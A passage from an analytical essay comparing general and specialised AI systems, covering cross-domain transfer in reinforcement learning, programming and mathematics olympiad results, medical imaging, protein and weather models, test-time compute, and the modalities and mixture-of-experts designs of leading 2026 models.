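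The closest comparison for sound is the speech experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which measured prediction rather than reasoning. Developers can apparently add sight to a broad model without making it much worse at handling text. There is much less evidence that sight makes the model better at mathematical or scientific problems that contain no pictures.

### Whether practice at mathematics and code carries over

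R1 learned to reason by practising on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. If such practice also improves other kinds of work, a broad model has a large advantage, because it can use in biology what it learned in mathematics. If it doesn't, Tom Reed's view that AI must practise each skill separately looks stronger.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares six fields. Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other fields, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those tasks directly. The paper proposes that models had already learned a lot about the first three fields in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning drew this knowledge out. Within mathematics and code, training on other fields helped more with easy problems than with hard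 ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. Its mathematics improved after training on any of four fields and its science improved less readily, while its performance on logic and puzzles barely changed after training on the others.

If that explanation is right, practice at mathematics teaches a model to make better use of knowledge it already has. Such practice would help little in a field almost absent from the pretraining data, such as the unrecorded business negotiations Reed had in mind.

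Some experiments found wider transfer. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at algorithmic tasks raised scores in algebra by 29.1 per cent and in geometry by 22.3 per cent. Models that practised games improved by 21.8 per cent in algebra, even though they did poorly at the games. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights practised mathematics while running code, and it also improved in physics, biology, business and philosophy. Its answers became shorter while it used its tools for more rounds. The model probably carried over a way of working with tools rather than facts about the other subjects.

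Training on one kind of task can also teach a model a strategy that fails on another. *Gym-V* (2026) tests transfer between six kinds of visual problem. For each kind of training, it adds up the improvements on all six, ignoring any losses. Training on cognition tasks gave a total of 33.1, while training on geometry gave only 17.1. Geometry training also lowered some other scores, apparently because the model had learned a default strategy that didn't work elsewhere. Transfer was weaker and more fragile in games that took several turns.

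A large gain on an unfamiliar test can be misleading. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and its score on a separate mathematics test rose from 13 to 65 per cent. But 42 of those 52 points came during the imitation stage, largely because the model learned to write its answers in the format the grader required. The later 10 points, from reinforcement learning, are better evidence that the model improved at mathematics.

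Training specialists first can produce a better broad model than training on everything at once. *SEAgent* (2025) first trained one agent to operate several computer programs, and it did worse than agents that each practised on one program. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' successful attempts and gave it more practice across all the programs. This model beat both the first generalist and the team of specialists. Gato also learned from specialists, but it did not end up ahead of them.

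### The Intern-S1-Pro comparison in biology

In March 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Intern-S1-Pro*, which describes a general mixture-of-experts model with one trillion weights, about 22 billion of them active for each token. The model handles text, images and scientific time series such as heart recordings. The laboratory compared it on 21 tasks with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model for biological sequences.

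| Task | Specialised model | Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Protein function (type of enzyme) | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Binding of antibodies to their targets | 10.26 | 44.76 |
| Protein stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Interaction of RNA with proteins | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Family of non-coding RNA | 63.09 | 34.50 |
| Average of all 21 tasks | 39.24 | 52.45 |

Intern-S1-Pro led on 17 of the tasks and trailed on four. Both models learned from the same underlying biological data, and the laboratory credits the difference to the general model's larger size and stronger reasoning. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two factors. A trillion-weight model trained only on biology might have done just as well. The laboratory had also rewritten the biological data in more fluent language for its own model, which could account for some of the gain.

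The specialised model scored only 2.57 on fluorescence, so it had probably barely learned to predict it. Without fluorescence and enzyme type, the average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8. That is still substantial, and it shows that a specialised model does not always win in its own field. However, a convincing test of breadth would hold size and wording constant and change only the amount of general training.

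The laboratory also found that mixing scientific and general data directly could cause negative transfer, in which training on one kind of data worsens performance on another. To help prevent this, it put one kind of instruction before the scientific examples and another before the general ones, so that a single broad model could treat them as different contexts.

### Why lower prediction error need not mean superhuman skill

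A scaling law predicts average loss, which can barely change when a model gains an important skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 records the decisive step in an experiment, and a better model raises the probability it gives that token from 10 to 90 per cent. The average loss falls by (log 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002, which is far too little to notice in most of these experiments. A model could also reduce its loss by predicting common phrases better, without learning anything new about chemistry. Shukor and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models ranked in the same order by loss and by test score, but they regard the link between loss and practical performance as an open question.

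Learning to predict experts' work also doesn't necessarily teach a model to surpass them. Reed and colleagues compared Gato with an Atari network that imitated recorded play. The network beat the average human on all 44 games whose recordings contained play at that level. On the other seven, both the network and the agents that made the recordings scored below the human average. This limit is not absolute, since Gato slightly outperformed its expert at stacking blocks after fine-tuning. But training a model to predict scientific papers, even perfectly, does not directly reward it for being better than the scientists who wrote them. AlphaGo surpassed human play only by training against itself.

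Most of these experiments were also small. The 30-billion-weight speech model took about 6 × (30 billion) × (50 billion) = 9 × 10²¹ operations to train, 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer than Aguirre's estimate for the leading models of early 2025. In the experiments that measured competition between modalities, it shrank as models grew, so some of the negative results may disappear in larger models. The gains may change too. To measure them at the scale of a leading model, a company would have to train a second model of the same size on narrower data and compare the two.

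## Contests between specialised and general systems

Companies rarely train two large models that differ only in breadth, but they often enter finished systems in the same contest or test them on the same questions. The results show which kind of system was ahead at the time, but less about why. Some specialised systems are broad models that a company trained further for one job, and general models overtook the best known of these within a year. Others are networks trained only on data from one field, such as weather maps, and these have kept their lead for much longer.

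### o1-ioi against o3

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants had ten hours to solve them and could make up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem is divided into subtasks of varying difficulty, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1 with extra reinforcement learning on programming. Engineers also designed a strategy for choosing what to submit, which OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes:

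1. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. The model wrote random test inputs, along with programs to check that the inputs were valid.
3. Software ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
4. A scoring formula, tuned on earlier years' problems, ranked the groups.
5. The system submitted the best candidate from the best group, beginning with the hardest subtasks.

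OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without this strategy. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had reasoned longest. OpenAI also compared the models on CodeForces, a website whose ratings work much like those in chess.

| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | Not reported |
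| o1-ioi without the selection strategy | 1,807 | 156 (random choice of submissions) |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points, so o3 would have won gold, while o1-ioi finished around the middle of the field. Specialisation still raised o1's rating by 541 points, 134 from the extra training and 407 from choosing better submissions, but o3's rating was 1,051 points higher than o1's. For some problems, o3 had also learned to check its fast program against a slow, simple one it had written, which does part of the job of the hand-designed strategy.

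OpenAI trained o3 with much more computing power than o1, so this was a contest between an older specialised model and a newer general one. A version of o3 with the same extra training and selection might have scored even higher. Still, the result suggests that a specialised version of a broad model can lose its advantage as soon as the next broad model appears.

### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

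The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) took place in Baku on 4 September 2025. Teams had five hours for 12 problems and got credit only for programs that passed every hidden test. The best of the 139 university teams solved 11.

An OpenAI system solved all 12 of the contest's problems. Willison (2025) quotes the company's researchers as saying that it combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, and that they had trained neither specifically for the contest. The models could run code but had no internet access. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. The system was a composite, but both of its models were broad.

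Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025), published by Google, describes how several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran tests and improved their programs using all the agents' attempts. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Neither company disclosed how much computing power it used.

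General models did even better in July 2026 at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an invitational contest for some of the world's best programmers. In an exhibition match, an OpenAI model with a small harness solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The best human scored 4,300. The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's system also won the other division, where contestants look for the best possible solution to an open-ended problem, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. OpenAI sponsored the event.

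A specialised system then had its own success at the 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how a team at NVIDIA fine-tuned the company's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, on worked solutions to programming problems. The resulting model, Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human. The team kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it.

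Ultra-CC worked in five rounds. In each, it generated a batch of programs, submitted ten, and used the scores to guide the next batch. It generated up to 1,800 programs per problem (200 in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the last), or up to 10,800 in total. If each program took about 84,000 tokens, as the model's answers to the 2025 problems did, the whole run produced roughly 900 million tokens. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 chips at once.

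This success depended on a general model as well as on specialisation. The worked solutions used in training came from GLM-5.2, a general Chinese model, which averaged 66.0 per cent on the 2025 IOI problems with one attempt at each. Fine-tuning raised Ultra-CC's average from 45.5 to 59.4 per cent, so NVIDIA's specialised model still scored below the general model it learned from.

Specialisation had a larger effect on a small model. Nano-CC, which activates 3 billion weights per token, rose from 21.7 to 48.5 per cent after similar training and some reinforcement learning. That put it slightly ahead of the original Nemotron-3-Ultra, which activates 55 billion. A company that cares about running costs could reasonably prefer the small specialised model, even though larger general models score higher.

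### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students two sessions of four and a half hours to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check every step of a proof. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold, but took up to three days.

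A year later, general language models read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five problems for 35 points. OpenAI did not enter, but it announced the same score for an experimental model that had used no tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google gave this version of its general model extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about olympiad questions. Google did not publish a score without these additions, so the contest shows that a broad model with some specialised help could overtake a system built around formal proofs, but not how much of the gain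 came from breadth.

The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) explains that AI companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline without human help. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) says the organisers graded these two results, and distinguishes them from four perfect scores in a separate test by the investor Deedy Das. Agents based on Claude graded that test.

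| Year | System | Kind | Points out of 42 | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised pair | 28 | Two mathematicians, using the IMO's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | General, with extra mathematics training | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | General | 35 | Not the IMO; OpenAI did not enter |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Not disclosed in detail | 42 | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
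| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
| 2026 | Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | General, apart from Axiom Math's | 42 each | Claude-based agents |

The IMO coordinators who marked Google's answers in 2025 confirmed that they were correct but did not check how Google had produced them. For 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu have not published enough to compare the size of their systems, the computing power they used or the number of attempts, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) points out.

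A system from Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI specifically for mathematics, tied with three general systems at the Olympiad. When both kinds of system get everything right, the Olympiad can no longer show which is better. Research problems are more likely to show a difference. In May 2026 a general OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem set by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to a June Nature article about a new test made of unpublished research problems.

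### Medical images

The best-controlled comparison comes from medicine. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared general models that process images and text with medical versions of similar size and the same design. One pair was Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data. They tested 18 models on 12 datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology.

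Without further training, the medical models did better than the general ones on some datasets, mainly those with kinds of image that were common in their training data. Even there, the advantage varied between model families. Zhong and colleagues then gave the general models a small amount of further training. For diagnosis, they trained only a simple classifier on the network's output. For answering questions, they trained a small set of added weights and the part that passes image information to the language model. The adapted general models often matched or beat the best unadapted medical ones.

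The researchers fine-tuned only the general models in that comparison, which suits a hospital deciding whether to adapt a cheap general model or use a medical one as it is. For a more even comparison, they fine-tuned both on unfamiliar kinds of image, and the general models again often matched or beat the medical ones. So extensive medical training gave models an advantage on familiar kinds of image, but a small amount of fine-tuning could usually make up for it. A general model fine-tuned for one hospital task is also a specialised system, of the cheap kind in the earlier cost calculation.

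Results differ when a system has to mark the exact outline of something in an image. In *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (Zhang, Chen and Zhou, 2025), three small specialised networks compete with Gemini's image generator, which received only a written instruction and no medical fine-tuning. The researchers measured how well each system's outline matched a human expert's with the Dice score,

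Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area in one + area in the other),

which is 100 per cent for a perfect match and zero for no overlap. They tested Gemini only on the 5 per cent of images where the specialist had done best and the 5 per cent where it had done worst.

| Task | Specialist's best images: specialist | Specialist's best images: Gemini | Specialist's worst images: specialist | Specialist's worst images: Gemini |
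|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growths in the bowel (polyps) | 97.4 | 87.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
| Blood vessels in the retina | 91.5 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 28.3 |
| Breast tumours in ultrasound | 95.2 | 70.5 | 3.1 | 21.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the general model performs better on hard images of polyps and tumours, perhaps because it has learned a broader concept of an object. But the way they chose the images weakens this conclusion. Suppose two equally good systems each fail on a random 5 per cent of images. The second will succeed on 95 per cent of the images where the first fails, and so will look far more robust. Gemini's scores of 21 to 24 per cent are also much too low for a doctor to rely on.

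The same selection makes the result for blood vessels more convincing, because the researchers picked the images on which the specialist performed worst, and the specialist still scored twice as high as Gemini. Knowing what a blood vessel is isn't enough for this task, which requires tracing hundreds of thin, faint lines with precision at almost every pixel.

### Questions from the laboratory

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions that experts wrote from published papers and their own experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. A typical question presents a spectrum, a microscope image or another experimental result, and the model must infer what the evidence supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent correct, compared with 25.0 per cent for the four science-specialised models. Gemini 4 Argon had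 the highest score, 54.9 per cent.

All four specialised models belong to the Intern family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the comparison is largely between one developer's models and the rest of the industry's. One of the four, Intern-S1-Pro, was the general model in the earlier biology comparison. It counts as specialised here because it is being compared with models like Gemini instead of a network for biological sequences. Han and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes several of the general models in the test. They note that differences in size, training and settings could account for some of the gap.

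Models of both kinds did worse on questions that crossed disciplines. Average accuracy was 38.6 per cent on questions within one discipline and 32.0 per cent on those that spanned two or three. This gives some support to the claim that research benefits from breadth, although the cross-disciplinary questions may have been harder for other reasons.

The mistakes suggest a role for specialised tools even where general models win. The typical model's most common error was reading an image imprecisely, such as taking the wrong value from a graph, which accounted for about a third of its mistakes. When Han and colleagues gave 11 general models optional tools, all 11 improved. Ten of them could search the web and run code, and Gemini 4 Argon could only search. Tools corrected 708 answers and made 250 correct ones wrong. More than a third of the corrections came from using code to measure or enlarge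 part of an image, so the models did better when they could measure instead of estimating by eye.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of many experiments. No general language model has shown comparable accuracy without using a specialised tool.

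AlphaFold 2 uses the protein's own sequence and those of related proteins in other species, which software finds in databases and lines up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Pairs that change together across thousands of species are therefore probably close together in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

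The network's design also has some geometry built in. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates each entry using the other pairs that share an amino acid with it. This suits distances, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. A later part of the network turns the table into three-dimensional positions in a way that does not depend on how the protein is rotated. Without these features, a network would have to learn these rules from examples, and AlphaFold 2 had fewer than 200,000 measured structures to learn from.

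Later systems needed less built-in geometry. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped the special treatment of rotations. In 2025 Apple's SimpleFold, which uses ordinary transformer layers, came close to the leading programs on standard tests. It was trained on millions of structures, most of them predicted by earlier networks. Built-in geometry may therefore matter most while data are scarce, and a broad model trained on enough structures might learn to predict them. Intern-S1-Pro's wins on protein questions don't yet show that a broad model can do this, because each answer was a category or a single number, whereas a structure predictor has to place thousands of atoms.

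For now, general models mostly use specialised ones as tools. In the Virtual Lab, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, agents running on GPT-4o planned a search for small antibodies against new variants of the coronavirus. They chose a protein language model, a version of AlphaFold to predict structures, and a physics-based program called Rosetta, and wrote the code to connect them. Human researchers then made and tested 92 of the designs, and two showed promising binding to newer variants.

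### Weather

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the weather from two descriptions of the global atmosphere six hours apart. Each gives temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at several heights, or 227 numbers at each of about 1.04 million points. The network predicts the state six hours later, then repeats the step from its own prediction. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes under a minute on one specialised chip.

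GraphCast's design suits the physics of weather. It passes information between neighbouring points on a globe and along longer links, so a change in one region can affect distant ones without hundreds of small steps. It learned from 39 years of consistent global weather records. In DeepMind's tests, it was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In 2025 the Centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one.

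A general language model would have trouble even taking in the data. One description of the atmosphere contains 227 × 1.04 million = 236 million numbers. If each took one token, the description would be 236 times too long for a model that accepts a million tokens. Developers could compress the maps into patches, as they do with photographs, but the model would still need to learn from the records that GraphCast used, and a small network already makes the forecasts with little computation.

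Some breadth helps within the field. Microsoft trained Aurora, a network with 1.3 billion weights, on many different weather and climate datasets, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical storms. It did better than existing systems on most of the measures tested. These tasks share much of their physics, so learning one helps with another. Aurora is broader than GraphCast, but it can't do language tasks such as writing an evacuation notice.

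General models can use forecasts from specialised ones. In Google's Earth AI, announced in 2025, Gemini combines weather predictions with population maps and satellite images to work out which communities a storm threatens. General models can also build specialised ones. Another Google system from 2025 used a language model to write and repeatedly improve scientific software. It produced 14 programs that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States more accurately than the official combination of forecasts.

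### Which features predict the winner

General models usually do best when the answer is text, code or a choice between options, while specialised networks usually lead when it is a large set of precise numbers.

| Task | Form of the answer | Can someone check the answer objectively? | Knowledge needed from elsewhere | Which led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | Code | Yes, within seconds | Some | General models, except that fine-tuned ones do well on a large budget |
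| Olympiad mathematics | Written proof | Yes, with expert graders or a formal language | Some | General in 2025; tied at full marks in 2026 |
| Medical diagnosis and questions | Category or choice | Mostly | A lot | Roughly level after cheap adaptation |
| SEE | Mostly choices, short answers or single numbers | Yes | A lot | General |
| Blood vessels in the retina | Map of pixels | Yes, against an expert's outline | Little | Specialised |
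| Protein structure | Positions of thousands of atoms | Yes, after an experiment | Little | Specialised |
| Weather | Hundreds of millions of numbers | Yes, a few days later | Little | Specialised |

Every task in the table has checkable answers in some form, so checkability doesn't predict which kind of system wins. Checkable answers help developers train both kinds. Quick checks also make it worthwhile to generate many attempts, which helped o1-ioi and Ultra-CC as well as the general models.

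The effect of background knowledge is harder to judge, because the tasks that need little of it are also the ones with large numerical answers. SEE partly separates these two factors. Its questions need wide knowledge, and the general models won, but their most common mistakes came from reading images imprecisely. This suggests that knowledge and numerical precision both matter.

Intern-S1-Pro's results in biology fit this pattern less well. It won on enzymes and lost on RNA families, although the answers in both tasks are simple categories. The difference might come from how much each model had learned about each kind of sequence. If so, a specialised network's lead in one field will not be permanent, because broad models will improve as developers train them on more scientific data.

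The pattern so far fits a system that combines general and specialised models better than it fits one broad model or many specialised ones. General models already plan and write code well enough to use a protein or weather predictor, but they cannot yet produce the predictor's numbers by themselves.

### Differences in size and budget

A contest can reverse its result if one system gets more attempts. Suppose that a system solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and that a reliable test recognises a correct answer. Its chance of success within *k* attempts is

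1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a weaker system has a probability *p* = 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. When a test can identify the correct answer, the weaker system is therefore more likely to succeed than a stronger one with a single attempt and *p* = 0.5. Without a test, it has to choose one of its answers at random, and its chance stays at 10 per cent. Extra computing power therefore helps most in fields such as programming, where answers can be tested.

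By NVIDIA's figures, making 200 attempts at the 2025 IOI problems raised Nano-CC's score nearly as much as specialised training did. The original general version scored 130 out of 600 with one attempt and 272 when it kept the best results from 200. Specialised training raised the single-attempt score to 291, and the specialised version scored 461 with 200 attempts.

Small general models have reached gold in the same way. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They generated many programs, sorted them into groups and submitted representatives of different groups. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained in several fields that activates only 3 billion weights for each token. The model scored one point above the gold threshold of 438.3 with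 up to 2,000 attempts and about 508 with 5,000.

Costs also vary widely in mathematics. When the software company Cline ran several models on the 2026 IMO problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that this was roughly 140 times cheaper than Claude Fable 5, which implies a cost of about $17 for Fable 5.

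Size distorts the comparisons in science and medicine too. The outlining tests compared a huge commercial model that had no relevant fine-tuning with small networks trained specifically for those images. On SEE, many of the general models came from companies with far more computing power than Shanghai AI Laboratory. When Zhong and colleagues compared general and medical models of the same size and design, most of the difference disappeared after light adaptation. Some of the 12-point gap on SEE therefore probably comes from resources rather than breadth.

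The IOI result could change for the same reason. GLM-5.2 beat Ultra-CC when each had one attempt, but NVIDIA did not report a score for GLM-5.2 with 760 chips and the same five rounds. That run would show whether specialised training or the amount of compute put Ultra-CC ahead of the best human.

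## What the strongest systems of 2026 perceive, produce and consist of

The leading AI products of November 2026 are broad models that accept text and images and mostly produce text. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on an index that combines many tests.

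### Modality profiles

Fable 5.2 handles fairly few modalities for such a strong model. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) cites an Amazon data sheet that lists text and images as inputs and only text as output. OpenAI's flagship also reads images. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) describes it copying a slide template from a screenshot, including the font size. OpenAI offers image generation under a separate name, Images 2.6.

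| Developer and model | Takes in | Produces | Separate models and versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Text and images | Text and code | Images 2.6 for pictures; GPT-6.1 Terra for fast computer use; GPT-6 Cyber for security work |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Text and images | Text and code | Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations |
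| Google: Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Text, images, sound and video | Text and code | Veo for video; Nano Banana Pro for pictures; Gemini Robotics for robots |
| Meta: Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Text and images | Text and code | Movie Gen for video; V-JEPA 2 for predicting video and planning robot movements |
| xAI: Grok 4 (July 2025) | Text and images | Text and code | Grok Imagine for pictures and video; Grok Code Fast for programming |
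| Alibaba: Qwen3-Omni (September 2025), with weights that anyone can download | Text, images, sound and video | Text and speech | Qwen3-Coder for programming; Qwen-Image for pictures |

The last four rows describe models from 2025, and newer models from the same companies may handle more kinds of data. In every row except Alibaba's, the main model produces only text and code, however many kinds of data it takes in.

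Products with separate names can share a network. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw pictures with the same network that wrote its text, but OpenAI sold image generation to developers as a separate product, gpt-image-1. So the last column is only a rough guide to how many networks a company has trained.

Text output can also lead to physical products. Fable 5.2 designed a voice-assistant hub, a USB speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, which engineers at the hardware company Diode then built. According to Anthropic, all three worked without electrical changes. Libnanews reports that the model had no connection to test instruments or manufacturing machines, and that nobody had put the devices through full electrical validation, heat tests or certification. The model did only the desk work, much as Alex does in Cotra's description.

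Models that accept the same modalities can differ greatly in how well they handle them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the earlier flagship, reports a test of transcribing printed string quartets, in which a perfect transcription scores 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra 0.84, although both accept images. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a button or other element in a screenshot, the score rose from 76.9 to 92.7 per cent.

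### Why an "expert" is not a specialist

Google describes Gemini 3 Pro as a mixture of experts, and most large open-weight models use the same design. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept the designs of their flagship models secret.

An ordinary transformer layer applies the same weights to every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and a small *router* that picks a few of them for each token. If the token arrives as a list of numbers *x*, the layer's output is

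*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the chosen experts.

*E*ᵢ(*x*) is expert *i*'s output for the token, and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives that output. With two chosen experts weighted 0.7 and 0.3, the combined output is 0.7*E*₁(*x*) + 0.3*E*₂(*x*). The next layer chooses again from its own experts. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-R1 picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and adds one that is always active. It therefore uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than an ordinary network of the same size.

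An expert is a part of one layer, trained together with the rest of the model. Its input is a list of partly processed numbers from the layer below, so it cannot answer a question by itself. Two neighbouring words in a medical question may go to different experts. Developers also usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly among experts so that no hardware sits idle, which makes a neat division by subject less likely.

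Some division by subject still appears. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran five open-weight models on questions from several fields and recorded which experts handled the tokens. A field's isolation score is one minus the average cosine similarity between its pattern of expert use and those of the other fields. A score of 0 means every field uses the experts in the same proportions, and 1 means the field shares no experts with any other.

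| Model | Medicine | Law | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

They also measured how unevenly each field uses the experts. On medicine, the Qwen model's use was as uneven as if it had used 37 per cent of its experts equally and the rest not at all. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 73 per cent. Part of the separation may reflect vocabulary, since medical and legal texts use different words. Wang and colleagues also caution that specialised routing doesn't guarantee good answers, but they report large improvements in particular fields from further training that concentrated on each field's most specialised expert paths, using 15 per cent of the original training resources. The paths therefore apparently hold some knowledge of the field. A model like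 Qwen's is still one broad model, though its experts partly divide the work in a way nobody designed.

### Routing between models and parallel agents

Software can also route a whole request to one of several complete models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned at length. The main reason is cost. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much, at $2 and $10. If Sol handles 80 per cent of requests and both models use the same number of tokens per request, the bill is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 40 per cent of what Astra alone would cost.

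Safeguards are another reason to switch models. Fable 5.2 can refuse a request that seems dangerous, and a different model may then take over. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, excluded nine of Fable 5.2's 122 tasks because a fallback model had been involved. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for developers, the customer's own software has to arrange the switch. Two customers who say they use Fable 5.2 may therefore be running different composite systems.

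*Parallel agents* are usually copies of one model working on different parts of a job. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system, with drivers, storage, windows and an installer. In another, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to convert the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Formal proof suits this method unusually well because the computer checks each part separately, so one agent can build on another's result without having to trust it.

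Anthropic chose and ran both projects itself, so they show what the method can achieve under favourable conditions. They also differ from patchwork AGI, because a thousand copies of Fable 5.2 all have the same gaps.

### Versions for security and law

Companies adapt their broad models to particular jobs in several ways. The smallest adaptation changes only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) describes its product for lawyers as a "model configuration", which suggests different instructions, tools or settings rather than a new network. OpenAI reports that this product scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on legal assignments.

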